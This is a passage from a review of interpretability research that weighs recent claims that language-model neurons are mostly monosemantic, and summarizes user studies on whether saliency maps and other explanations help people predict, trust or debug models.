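Interpretability tools changed to match the new view, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that few current tools are built on neurons. Some researchers kept working on neurons anyway. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons.

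### The pictures reread

Cammarata challenged the 2020 pictures themselves in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in October 2026 and presented as a working hypothesis. Cammarata writes that the car-and-dog circuit was the only one the team showed and "the only one I ever saw", and knows of no other published example. Cammarata also says that no later neuron reads the combination. In the four-neuron example, this would be like finding that car fronts activate neurons 1 and 3 but nothing downstream adds the two together, in which case the car signal would not be stored at all.

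高 reports Cammarata's explanation that the neurons looked like dog detectors in large part because of the synthesized images. The training data contained far more dogs than cars, and the network had many neurons for dogs, so a program searching for the image that activated a neuron most strongly tended to drift toward dogs and stay there. Cammarata's group adjusted the program to follow the way real photographs activate the network. They also traced gradients through the circuit and ablated parts of it. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which appear in many photographs of both dogs and cars.

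The view of the cat-and-car neuron also changed. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), another Chinese account, reports that Cammarata now thinks it detects a sharp V shape that opens outward. Fox faces, flames and jets of water also activate it, while soft, round shapes suppress it.

The flames and jets of water are useful evidence because nobody looking for cats or cars would have predicted them. But they are all examples that fit the V-shape interpretation, and someone who has thought of V shapes will easily find more. The interpretation would be more convincing if researchers also reported how often the neuron fails to activate for V shapes such as open scissors or shirt collars. The new account of the dog neurons has better support because it also uses evidence from changing the network.

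### Branches that grow from one another

Cammarata proposes that most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function and gains related ones. In a language model, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

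This idea could explain too much. In 高's illustration, a neuron for rapeseed flowers spreads to other yellow things, then to round ones, then to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. With enough such steps, a reader could connect almost any two concepts. But researchers can test the idea with saved copies of the model. If it is right, "iy" should appear first in training, then "diy", then the full phrase. Cammarata says that watching neurons grow has become easier and that the pattern has held everywhere so far.

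Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear. DeepTech深科技 describes an experiment that cut one layer of Inception-V1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run short of neurons, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated things. According to 高, they instead covered broader shapes, and one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at particular angles.

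This is a real problem for the claim that a network with too few neurons will mix concepts arbitrarily, but it is a weaker test of superposition than it seems, because curves appear in almost every photograph. As the four-neuron example shows, sharing neurons works only when concepts rarely appear together, so curves are among the last things we would expect to share neurons. Rare facts in a language model are better candidates for sharing.

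### Tools, architecture or a looser standard

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can take large positive or large negative values, and Cammarata's team counted each sign separately as a "pole." About 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and the team did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

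Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes the standard easier to meet. A neuron that responds to Colorado when positive and to boats when negative has two clean poles, even though the whole neuron responds to two unrelated things. Counting this way is reasonable because later layers can process positive and negative values differently. But the 2023 figures were for whole neurons, and DeepTech深科技 rightly warns against comparing 1.7% with 90%, because the models, tools and definitions all differ.

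The Titanic neuron shows how much a tool can affect the count. The tool classified the neuron's activations using only the preceding text, and it labeled some of them as unrelated to the Titanic. Cammarata found that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which was evident from the model's prediction.

The number of jobs the same neuron appears to have depends on the activation threshold and on how broadly each job is described. The neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on text about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose it fires on 1,000 passages, of which 300 are about the ship, 400 about other voyages and 300 about steam engines. An auditor could count one job (the Titanic) by including only the strongest 300, one job (travel in the age of steam) by using a broader description, or three jobs by counting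 each topic separately. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against relying too heavily on any single score. Among strong activations in the sets examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small.

Mistakes like the one about "boat" make neurons look messier than they are, and finding them raises the score. An auditor who expects neurons to be clean will look hardest at the ones that seem messy, and may be slower to check whether a neuron that seems clean has a second function they missed. One remedy would be to have people judge neurons and random mixtures of neurons without knowing which is which.

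Architecture is the easiest of the three explanations to isolate, and the evidence on it is good. Cammarata retrained an image network with newer design features, keeping the size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99–100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

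When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy. So the trouble researchers had in 2020 came partly from the network they chose, whose last layers really were hard to read, and partly from their tools, which made those layers look worse. Consistent with this, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* concludes that neurons in AlexNet, an even older image network, give less complete and less understandable explanations than the principal components of its activations.

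The contribution of better tools is harder to determine for language models. One test would be to apply the 2026 methods to GPT-2 and the 2023 scoring to Qwen3-32B. If GPT-2's score rose from 1.7% to about 80%, tools and standards would explain most of the change. If it stayed low, the models themselves would have to differ.

### Descriptions that predict a neuron

In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) replace the question of whether a neuron has one meaning with questions that are easier to answer with measurements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to send each token to only a few experts.

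Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass through the model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the extreme 3% at either end of its range. This helps justify Cammarata's focus on strong activations. But prediction error is an average over ordinary text, so a behavior that comes up once in 10,000 tokens could depend on weak activations without noticeably affecting it.

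Tigges and colleagues next traced what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output, and sorted these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A second model used each description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That accuracy is less useful for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, a judge that is right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires, will probably find that passage but also wrongly flag about 50 others.

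The simulation test is stricter, because a description that merely sounded right would not do well on it. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions, and the researchers measured how much of that damage they could undo by putting back activations simulated from the description. Where the neuron fired strongly, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

The random-direction baselines in the paper's analysis of modes matter as much as these scores. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found clear patterns as often for random directions in BERT as for neurons. If random directions also had only one or two modes each, the small number of modes would reflect the text or the sorting method rather than the neurons. A large gap between neurons and random directions would show that neurons are special directions, but not that they are better units than the features of a good sparse autoencoder.

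### What a neuron writes

Most of the evidence so far concerns the input side, meaning what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship program, looked at the output side. When a neuron has activation a, it adds

a · **w**

to the residual stream. The vector **w** is fixed by training, so a neuron always writes the same thing, more or less strongly, or its opposite.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Its automated label describes only the inputs it responds to and doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at the words promoted by the neuron's output vector, **w**, would also miss the name, because the relevant activations are negative and the neuron therefore adds −**w**.

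Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In the four-neuron example of superposition, neuron 1 has to feed the detectors for cats, cars and violins at once, so its output would be a mixture. If real neurons rarely output such mixtures, they probably aren't storing concepts in that way.

How far this goes depends on what counts as one concept. The two Johns share little besides a name, so the neuron has one function if it produces a word but two if it represents a person. The result also depends on the new tool Shone and Dunlap used to read the vectors, the J-lens (Jacobian lens), which uses gradients to translate a model's internal state into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages over many token positions, some of them noisy enough to corrupt the average.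 Their improved version discards the worst positions and filters out spurious words. Noise could make a neuron with one function appear to have several, and too much filtering could hide functions that are real.

Two other findings address older objections to neurons. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts.

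An auditor still needs to know what activates a neuron, because knowing that it promotes "John" doesn't tell them when it will. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the same researchers chose neurons by both what activates them and what they promote, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. That is a respectable result for units that need no training, and it doesn't depend on what counts as a neuron having one job.

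### Replies and remaining tests

The most detailed reply so far concerns sparsity. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, point out that the figure of 92.2% comes from one model and leaves out its shared expert, a group of neurons that is always on. Counting that group, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. They then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in error at 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

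| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The claim that each neuron has a clear job is consistent with these numbers, but they limit what we can conclude from it. If 3% of the neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for a single token were unexplained, that would be more than 8,000 neurons.

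The reply also suggests that a neuron in a mixture-of-experts model may look selective because it receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert, so the text has already been sorted. In two such models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai haven't yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

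In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models at or near full capacity to compress features by overlapping them in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, rather than in MLP neurons. Linsefors believes that overlap everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into components and found fewer active components in the MLP layers than neurons, whereas superposition there would require more components than neurons. On this view, researchers in 2020 had a reasonable theory but applied it to the wrong part of the network. The theory would still give them a reason to use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream.

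The new descriptions have done fairly well on one test that the 2023 labels failed. Huang and colleagues had found that neurons fired on an average of 64% of the texts written to fit those labels. In a test of 200 randomly chosen neurons described by DeepTech深科技, among the descriptions that the researchers could evaluate, 76% of new texts written to activate a neuron did so strongly. Texts with a similar meaning that should not have activated it did so 11% of the time. The thresholds differ, so the 76% and 64% figures aren't directly comparable, but texts with a similar meaning provide a more demanding check than random passages.

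The neuron descriptions have not yet been tested with a change of dataset as hard as the one that gave a single BERT neuron three unrelated readings. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results come from, and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. Large samples of ordinary text may contain few such inputs, but these are the cases where someone checking a model's safety most needs a description to be accurate. The 90% estimate also hasn't been checked by outsiders yet, and inneratom-ai say that a labeling study of it is next.

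## Experiments on whether visual explanations help people

Goodfire checked its neuron descriptions by having a second model use them to predict when a neuron would fire. Other researchers have given people similar tasks, in which participants study a picture that explains part of a network, then predict what the network will do with an input they haven't seen. If the picture is useful, they should predict better than people who didn't see it. This comparison is needed because people can often guess fairly well without any explanation.

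### Predicting what activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well synthesized images help people predict what activates units in Inception-V1. Participants had to tell which of two new photographs activated a unit very strongly and which activated it very weakly. They could consult examples of what activates the unit most and least, which were synthesized images in one condition and ordinary photographs in another.

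In the first experiment, 10 participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesized images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72% with synthesized images and 91% with photographs. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them.

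Photographs had a built-in advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a unit responds to natural images. That is fair for most purposes, but it doesn't settle whether photographs or synthesized images would better show how a unit responds to unusual images. The synthesized images did help, even though Inception-V1 processes them differently from photographs through most of its layers.

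Supporters of synthesized images had claimed a more specific advantage for them. Dogs' eyes and dogs' faces nearly always appear together in photographs, so photographs can't easily show which of the two activates a unit. A synthesized image might show only the eye. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by covering parts of photographs. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square hiding a different area. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. The task was to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. Each condition had 50 crowdworkers:

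| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesized images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |

People could reach 60% without examples because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter than others. The researchers found that always choosing the copy with the main object least hidden would score 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. People who saw examples of what activates the unit therefore scored only about 4 percentage points higher than they could have by following a rule that ignores the unit.

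The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage of synthesized images over photographs. The squares were also all the same size, and one large enough to hide an eye may hide much of the face, so the task is a rather imprecise test of whether synthesized images separate the eye from the face.

Larger and newer networks did not make the original task easier. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) later compared nine networks using answers from more than 1,900 crowdworkers. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on all nine. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on Inception-V1, which was almost a decade old. Photographs again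 helped more than synthesized images in every network tested with both.

This seems to conflict with Cammarata's report that newer design features made nearly all the neurons in an image network's last layer easy to interpret. However, the two studies used different networks and layers, and Cammarata judged whether neurons made sense, while the crowdworkers had to make predictions that could turn out wrong. Giving new participants the same prediction task on Cammarata's retrained network would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

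The 80% scores came from the easiest version of the task, with test images from the two extremes of each unit's range. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the experiment with less extreme test images, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Although only 1% of photographs would activate the unit more than such an image, accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthesized images. The units people understood well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder versions.

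Some decline was inevitable, because images with closer activations are harder to compare, even for someone who understands the unit. The researchers also considered whether the harder images might represent a separate behavior that the examples couldn't reveal. They found no sign of a separate peak in the activations, which tapered off smoothly. But activations could also taper off smoothly across different subjects, as they might in the imaginary unit that fires most strongly on basketball and less strongly on legal cases. The result therefore fits the technical checks on language models, in which top-activating examples were a poor guide to the rest of a neuron's behavior.

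### Predicting a classifier's answer

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that had exposed the photographer's tag in pictures of horses. In the study, 64 people with technical backgrounds predicted whether a network would report a cat, or a horse, in each of 14 photographs. Before answering, they studied 12 similar photographs along with the network's answers, and half of them also saw a saliency map for each of the 12.

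People with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them. Over 14 photographs, that is less than one more correct answer. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

The difference between the groups is more informative than either score, because the scores depend heavily on which photographs the researchers chose. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, sometimes mistakenly, so a participant who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%, though participants had no way of knowing this.

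The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was using. In the group with maps, 83.9% of these were features that a map could highlight, such as an animal's legs or outline. The figure was 54.6% in the group without maps, who more often mentioned color or the background. A network may well respond to a picture's overall brightness or contrast, but a saliency map can't highlight these properties because they don't belong to any one part of the picture. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps could lead people to neglect such properties. The experiment didn't establish which features the network used, so it is unclear which group's lists were more accurate.

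Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a similar experiment on classifiers of film reviews and census records. Their explanations were mostly lists of influential words or facts, rules and comparisons with known cases, so the results bear only indirectly on pictures of a network's internals. The design is still worth copying. The 32 undergraduates predicted a classifier's answers before and after seeing explanations, but were never tested on the exact inputs that had been explained, because many explanations reveal the classifier's answer. Hase and Bansal also balanced the classifier's right and wrong answers, so that participants couldn't do well just by working out the correct answer themselves.

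Of the 20 comparisons in their main results, two were statistically significant. LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's answers on altered copies of an input, improved people's predictions on census records by 11 percentage points. Explanations that compared an input with a typical case improved predictions about edited inputs by almost 10 points. About one comparison in 20 should look significant by chance, so these gains need to be replicated. The margins of error were around 10 points, so several of the other methods could have helped somewhat without the experiment detecting it.

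Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them with edited inputs. A combination of several methods received some of the best ratings but produced no clear improvement. Asking people whether they like or feel they understand a visualization is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it.

### Knowing when a model will be wrong

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to anticipate its mistakes. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, measured this with two scores:

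justified positive trust = images the person expected the model to get right / all images it got right

justified negative trust = images the person expected the model to get wrong / all images it got wrong

The first measure includes only images the model got right, and the second only those it got wrong. A person who always trusts the model scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so a good explanation should help with both.

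The experiment tested saliency maps for a network that identifies birds, not attention weights, despite the paper's title. It therefore adds little to the dispute about attention heatmaps. The 180 participants came from a university's psychology subject pool and had no background in computer vision. Eight groups each saw one type of explanation, and a ninth saw only the photographs and predictions.

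None of the five types of saliency map gave a significant improvement over no explanation. Explanations that told people how much a concept such as stripes mattered did better, as did those that indicated what change to the image would have led to a different answer. The paper gives no scores for this comparison, and an even split would put only 20 people in each group, so a moderate benefit from saliency maps could have gone undetected. People with the maps also ranked three networks of different quality no better than people without explanations did.

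A similar calculation from the results of Alqaraawi and colleagues shows that participants expected the network to be right on 79.4% of the photographs it got right, but wrong on only about 42% of those it got wrong. Overall, they expected a correct answer 67.3% of the time, but the network was right on only 42.9% of this deliberately difficult set. These numbers combine people who saw maps with people who didn't, so they don't show that maps caused the overconfidence. They do suggest that people can get slightly better at predicting a model on average and still fail to anticipate many of its errors.

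### Finding a fault

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a program that identifies dog breeds. They saw photographs, the program's answers and saliency maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the program, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a sound model, the median ratings with the three kinds of saliency map were 4, 4 and 3.

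Participants firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1, 2 and 1. They said this was mainly because its answers were wrong, which they could see without the maps. The maps should have been most useful for judging another model, which had learned to rely on the backgrounds of the photographs. Most participants noticed that its maps highlighted something unexpected, but its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some still recommended it.

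Maps of this kind do seem to have contained the information. In a technical test on a network that distinguished birds from dogs by the image background, the researchers compared its maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. The three kinds of map used with people scored 0.62 to 0.70 for similarity, while random noise scored almost 0. A map can therefore show a fault clearly enough for a numerical test to detect it and still leave people unsure what to conclude. Someone who sees a highlighted background has to decide whether it reflects a serious problem or a harmless oddity of the method.

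The reported groups in that experiment all saw maps, so it can't show how people would have rated the models without them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a group without explanations. They also told only some of the 200 participants that the model might rely on a spurious cue, a shortcut of the same kind as the photographer's tag. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The table shows their median ratings on the same five-point scale:

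| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of chosen concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that none of the explanations led people to reject the faulty model when they had no warning. The ratings support this, since no median without a warning was below 3, the midpoint of the five-point scale. But saliency maps seem to have made people more doubtful of the faulty model. People who saw the maps gave it a median of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw no explanation, and both groups gave the sound model a 4. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how much the maps increased doubt.

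The only group to reject the faulty model, with a median rating of 2, had received a warning and seen concept importance scores from TCAV. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies, such as a tag in the corner, so the user has to suspect a problem before TCAV can confirm it.

Technical tests in the same paper suggest that participants had good reason to hesitate over the saliency maps. The researchers added a tag to pictures of dogs and compared the maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. SmoothGrad, the saliency method used with participants, scored 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when the model ignored it. A viewer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it. The gap was wider on X-rays of hands, where the scores were 0.66 and 0.53.

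These results also help explain why Lapuschkin and colleagues could discover the photographer's tag without looking for it. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so a person who opened ten at random had an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. If only one picture in a hundred had the tag, the chance would be about 10%, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues could also edit pictures to test their suspicion, while the quality testers had to decide from the pictures alone.

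### How the display changes understanding and trust

The same information can affect people differently depending on how a tool presents it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a model that recommends loans. The model approved 24% of the men in a test set and 1.4% of the women. The 818 participants were crowdworkers, mostly with little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each saw explanations of seven loan decisions and answered questions about how the model worked, whether it was biased and whether they trusted it.

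In the first part, 438 people each used one of six existing displays. Higher numbers mean more of the quality in each column:

| Display | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: bar chart and table | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall: stacked arrows | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot: a single divided bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5: colored table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
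| Ceteris-paribus profiles: a graph for each factor | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors: if-then rules | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People understood the model best when the display directly showed how much each factor, such as age or sex, had contributed to the decision. Those who understood it better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28). The analysis suggests that this was because they noticed its bias, and lower trust is the right outcome for an unfair model. Users trusted the model most when they saw ceteris-paribus profiles, which scored second lowest on understanding and lowest on perceived bias, so a company that chose its display by user trust would have picked those profiles.

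The gap in understanding comes partly from the questions participants were asked. They had to name the most influential factor, which four of the displays show directly. A ceteris-paribus profile shows how the model's output would change if one factor changed, so its users had to work out overall influence from the shape of the graphs.

Kaufman and colleagues then ran three experiments in which they altered the display or the model. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

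| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding each factor's contribution to the profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the unfair model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a more complex display for the same unfair model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The last row is the most troubling, because it suggests that a designer could make an unfair model seem fairer without changing the model or noticeably reducing how well people understand it. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the paper's statistics imply. With about 75 people in each group, an effect of 0.20 would normally have a p-value of around 0.2, but the paper reports one below 0.001. The researchers probably counted each person's answers to the seven scenarios as separate observations. One person's answers tend to be similar, so seven of them provide less evidence than one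 answer from each of seven people. The effects of stated contributions on understanding and of the fairer model on trust are large enough to be convincing even with one score per person.

Participants' judgments of their own understanding were also poor, correlating at only 0.33 with their actual scores. Their trust was much more closely related to whether they liked the outcome. They trusted the model far more when they thought it would give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them (d = 1.26). This is only a correlation, but it is larger than the effect of any change to the display.

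### How far the results apply to researchers

Most participants in these experiments were crowdworkers or students, so professional researchers might get more from the same pictures. The little direct evidence suggests that expertise alone doesn't help much. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between people who knew about such networks and people who didn't, although a group of 23 is too small to rule out a moderate difference. In the experiment with covered photographs, the two lead authors did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers.

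These tasks gave experts little chance to use what they know. The crowdworkers in that experiment typically answered in 4 to 9 seconds, whereas a researcher may spend hours on one unit. Researchers can also look up more examples, edit a photograph or switch off part of the network, which the crowdworkers couldn't do. The scores therefore indicate how much people learn from a picture alone, and a researcher who uses it to start an investigation could learn much more. However, researchers may be more prone to confirmation bias than crowdworkers because they often have their own explanation to defend.

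The experiments also covered a limited range of models and tools. Many of the results concern Inception-V1, VGG-16 and other image networks that are now old and small, and none of the experiments tested feature dashboards or attribution graphs for language models. Top-activating photographs are similar enough to the passages on a dashboard that the sharp fall in accuracy at the 99th percentile should worry people who use dashboards. But passages may be easier or harder to generalize from than photographs, and a dashboard also includes a label and the words a feature promotes. None of these experiments has a comparable result for attribution graphs, which involve reading many features and connections at once.

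A blind audit would be closer to a researcher's actual work. One group trains a known flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it in a fixed time with different tools. To measure what a visualization adds, at least one team would need the same time, skill and access to the model without the visualization. Otherwise a team might find the flaw by reading the model's answers and credit the visualization. The quality testers who rejected the mislabeled dog-breed model also had maps, but they detected the problem from the model's wrong answers.

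## Analysts at work and the checks that reduce misreading

Studies of professionals working on a realistic problem can show more about how misreadings arise and which checks might prevent them than tests of crowdworkers and students can.

### Data scientists and planted errors

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The data came from the 1994 US census. Six participants used charts of a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each factor. Five used SHAP, which divides a more complex model's prediction among the factors. The researchers had interviewed six other data scientists about common problems in their work, and built those problems into the task:

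| Problem | What participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 10% of high earners had their age replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant factors | Education recorded twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Working hours sorted into bands such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | A question about whether the model would work today | 10 of 11 |
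| Too few cases | A request to improve the model using 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants hardly needed a chart to find the last two problems, since the questions pointed to them. They noticed the other four in only 11 of 44 cases, although the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. The participants still rated their understanding of the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

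The replaced ages produced a spike at 38 in the model's predictions. One participant saw it and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test and SHAP relied on the same faulty data, so their agreement could not rule out a problem with it.

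Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. For 97 of them, the researchers rearranged the factor names on the charts so that the least important factors appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw correct charts, so they weren't ignoring the content. But they were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and about as willing to deploy the model. Few people in any group said they were suspicious of the data, the model or the tool.

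For each of the three chart types, about half of the respondents also misdescribed what the score axis measured, and at most 5.6% described it accurately and completely. Respondents with more experience read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about using the model, but the correlation between experience and confidence in the model was only −0.27.

These charts showed tabular data, not activations inside a neural network. Researchers who study networks probably know their tools better than the survey respondents did. But the respondents could have noticed an absurd ranking from everyday knowledge of what affects income, and researchers have no comparable knowledge of what a neuron in layer 20 should do.

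A second tool helps only if people respond sensibly when it contradicts the first. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets, partly by measuring the fraction of top factors that two methods shared. If two lists of five share three factors, their agreement is 0.6. The methods often disagreed, and the data scientists in the study often resolved the conflict with improvised rules, such as choosing the explanation that better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition discards whichever explanation might have corrected a mistaken belief.

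There is much less evidence about interpretability researchers. *Gamut* (2019) studied professional data scientists using an interactive viewer and found that they often balanced simplicity against completeness and tailored explanations to their audience. Much of the evidence about people who study the inside of neural networks comes from their own accounts, such as Cammarata's essay about misread neurons. These accounts are valuable, but the researchers chose what to include. One of the few direct observations, made to evaluate the *DECODE* tool, involved three people.

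### How free exploration produces false findings

Someone who browses many charts will eventually see something striking by chance. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how often this happens by having people explore artificial data with known relationships. More than 60% of the insights that participants reported were false.

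According to Garg and Wang's (2022) course presentation on the study, *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*, the participants were university students who explored data about sleep or shopping with interactive charts. They reported an average of 5.5 insights each and made about 22 further comparisons that they didn't report. The researchers reconstructed these from recordings, eye tracking and the students' commentary.

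The 60% figure depends on how many real relationships the data contained, and a dataset with more of them would probably have led to fewer false insights. The shopping data had 12 attributes and so 66 possible pairs, but the researchers built in only six relationships. Someone who picked pairs at random and called them related would have been wrong about 91% of the time.

The same problem affects a researcher who browses feature dashboards. In the BERT study, both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the sets of random sentences. At that rate, a researcher who viewed 200 dashboards containing only random passages would see 28 false patterns on average, and would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one in the first 20.

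A researcher working alone would probably see more false patterns, because the 14% counts only patterns that both annotators reported. In another 38% of the sets, just one of them saw a pattern. The average annotator therefore saw a pattern in 33% of the sets (14 + 38/2), which would mean 66 false patterns in 200 dashboards. These estimates come from only 29 sets, so the figure of 28 could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 61.

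Even when some dashboards contain real patterns, false ones can outnumber them. Suppose 20 of the 200 features have a real pattern and the researcher recognizes all of them. If the researcher also sees a pattern in 14% of the other 180, that would add about 25 false patterns, so more than half of the 45 apparent discoveries would be wrong.

Garg and Wang describe three ways of checking the students' insights. Testing each insight statistically on the data that had suggested it cut the share of false findings to 11%. Testing on new data cut it to 4.6%. Testing on the original data while correcting for every comparison a student had made, including the unreported ones, cut it to 6%.

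The correction they used, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks m comparisons by p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. To keep the expected share of false findings at or below 5%, it compares the p-value ranked k with this threshold:

0.05 × k / m

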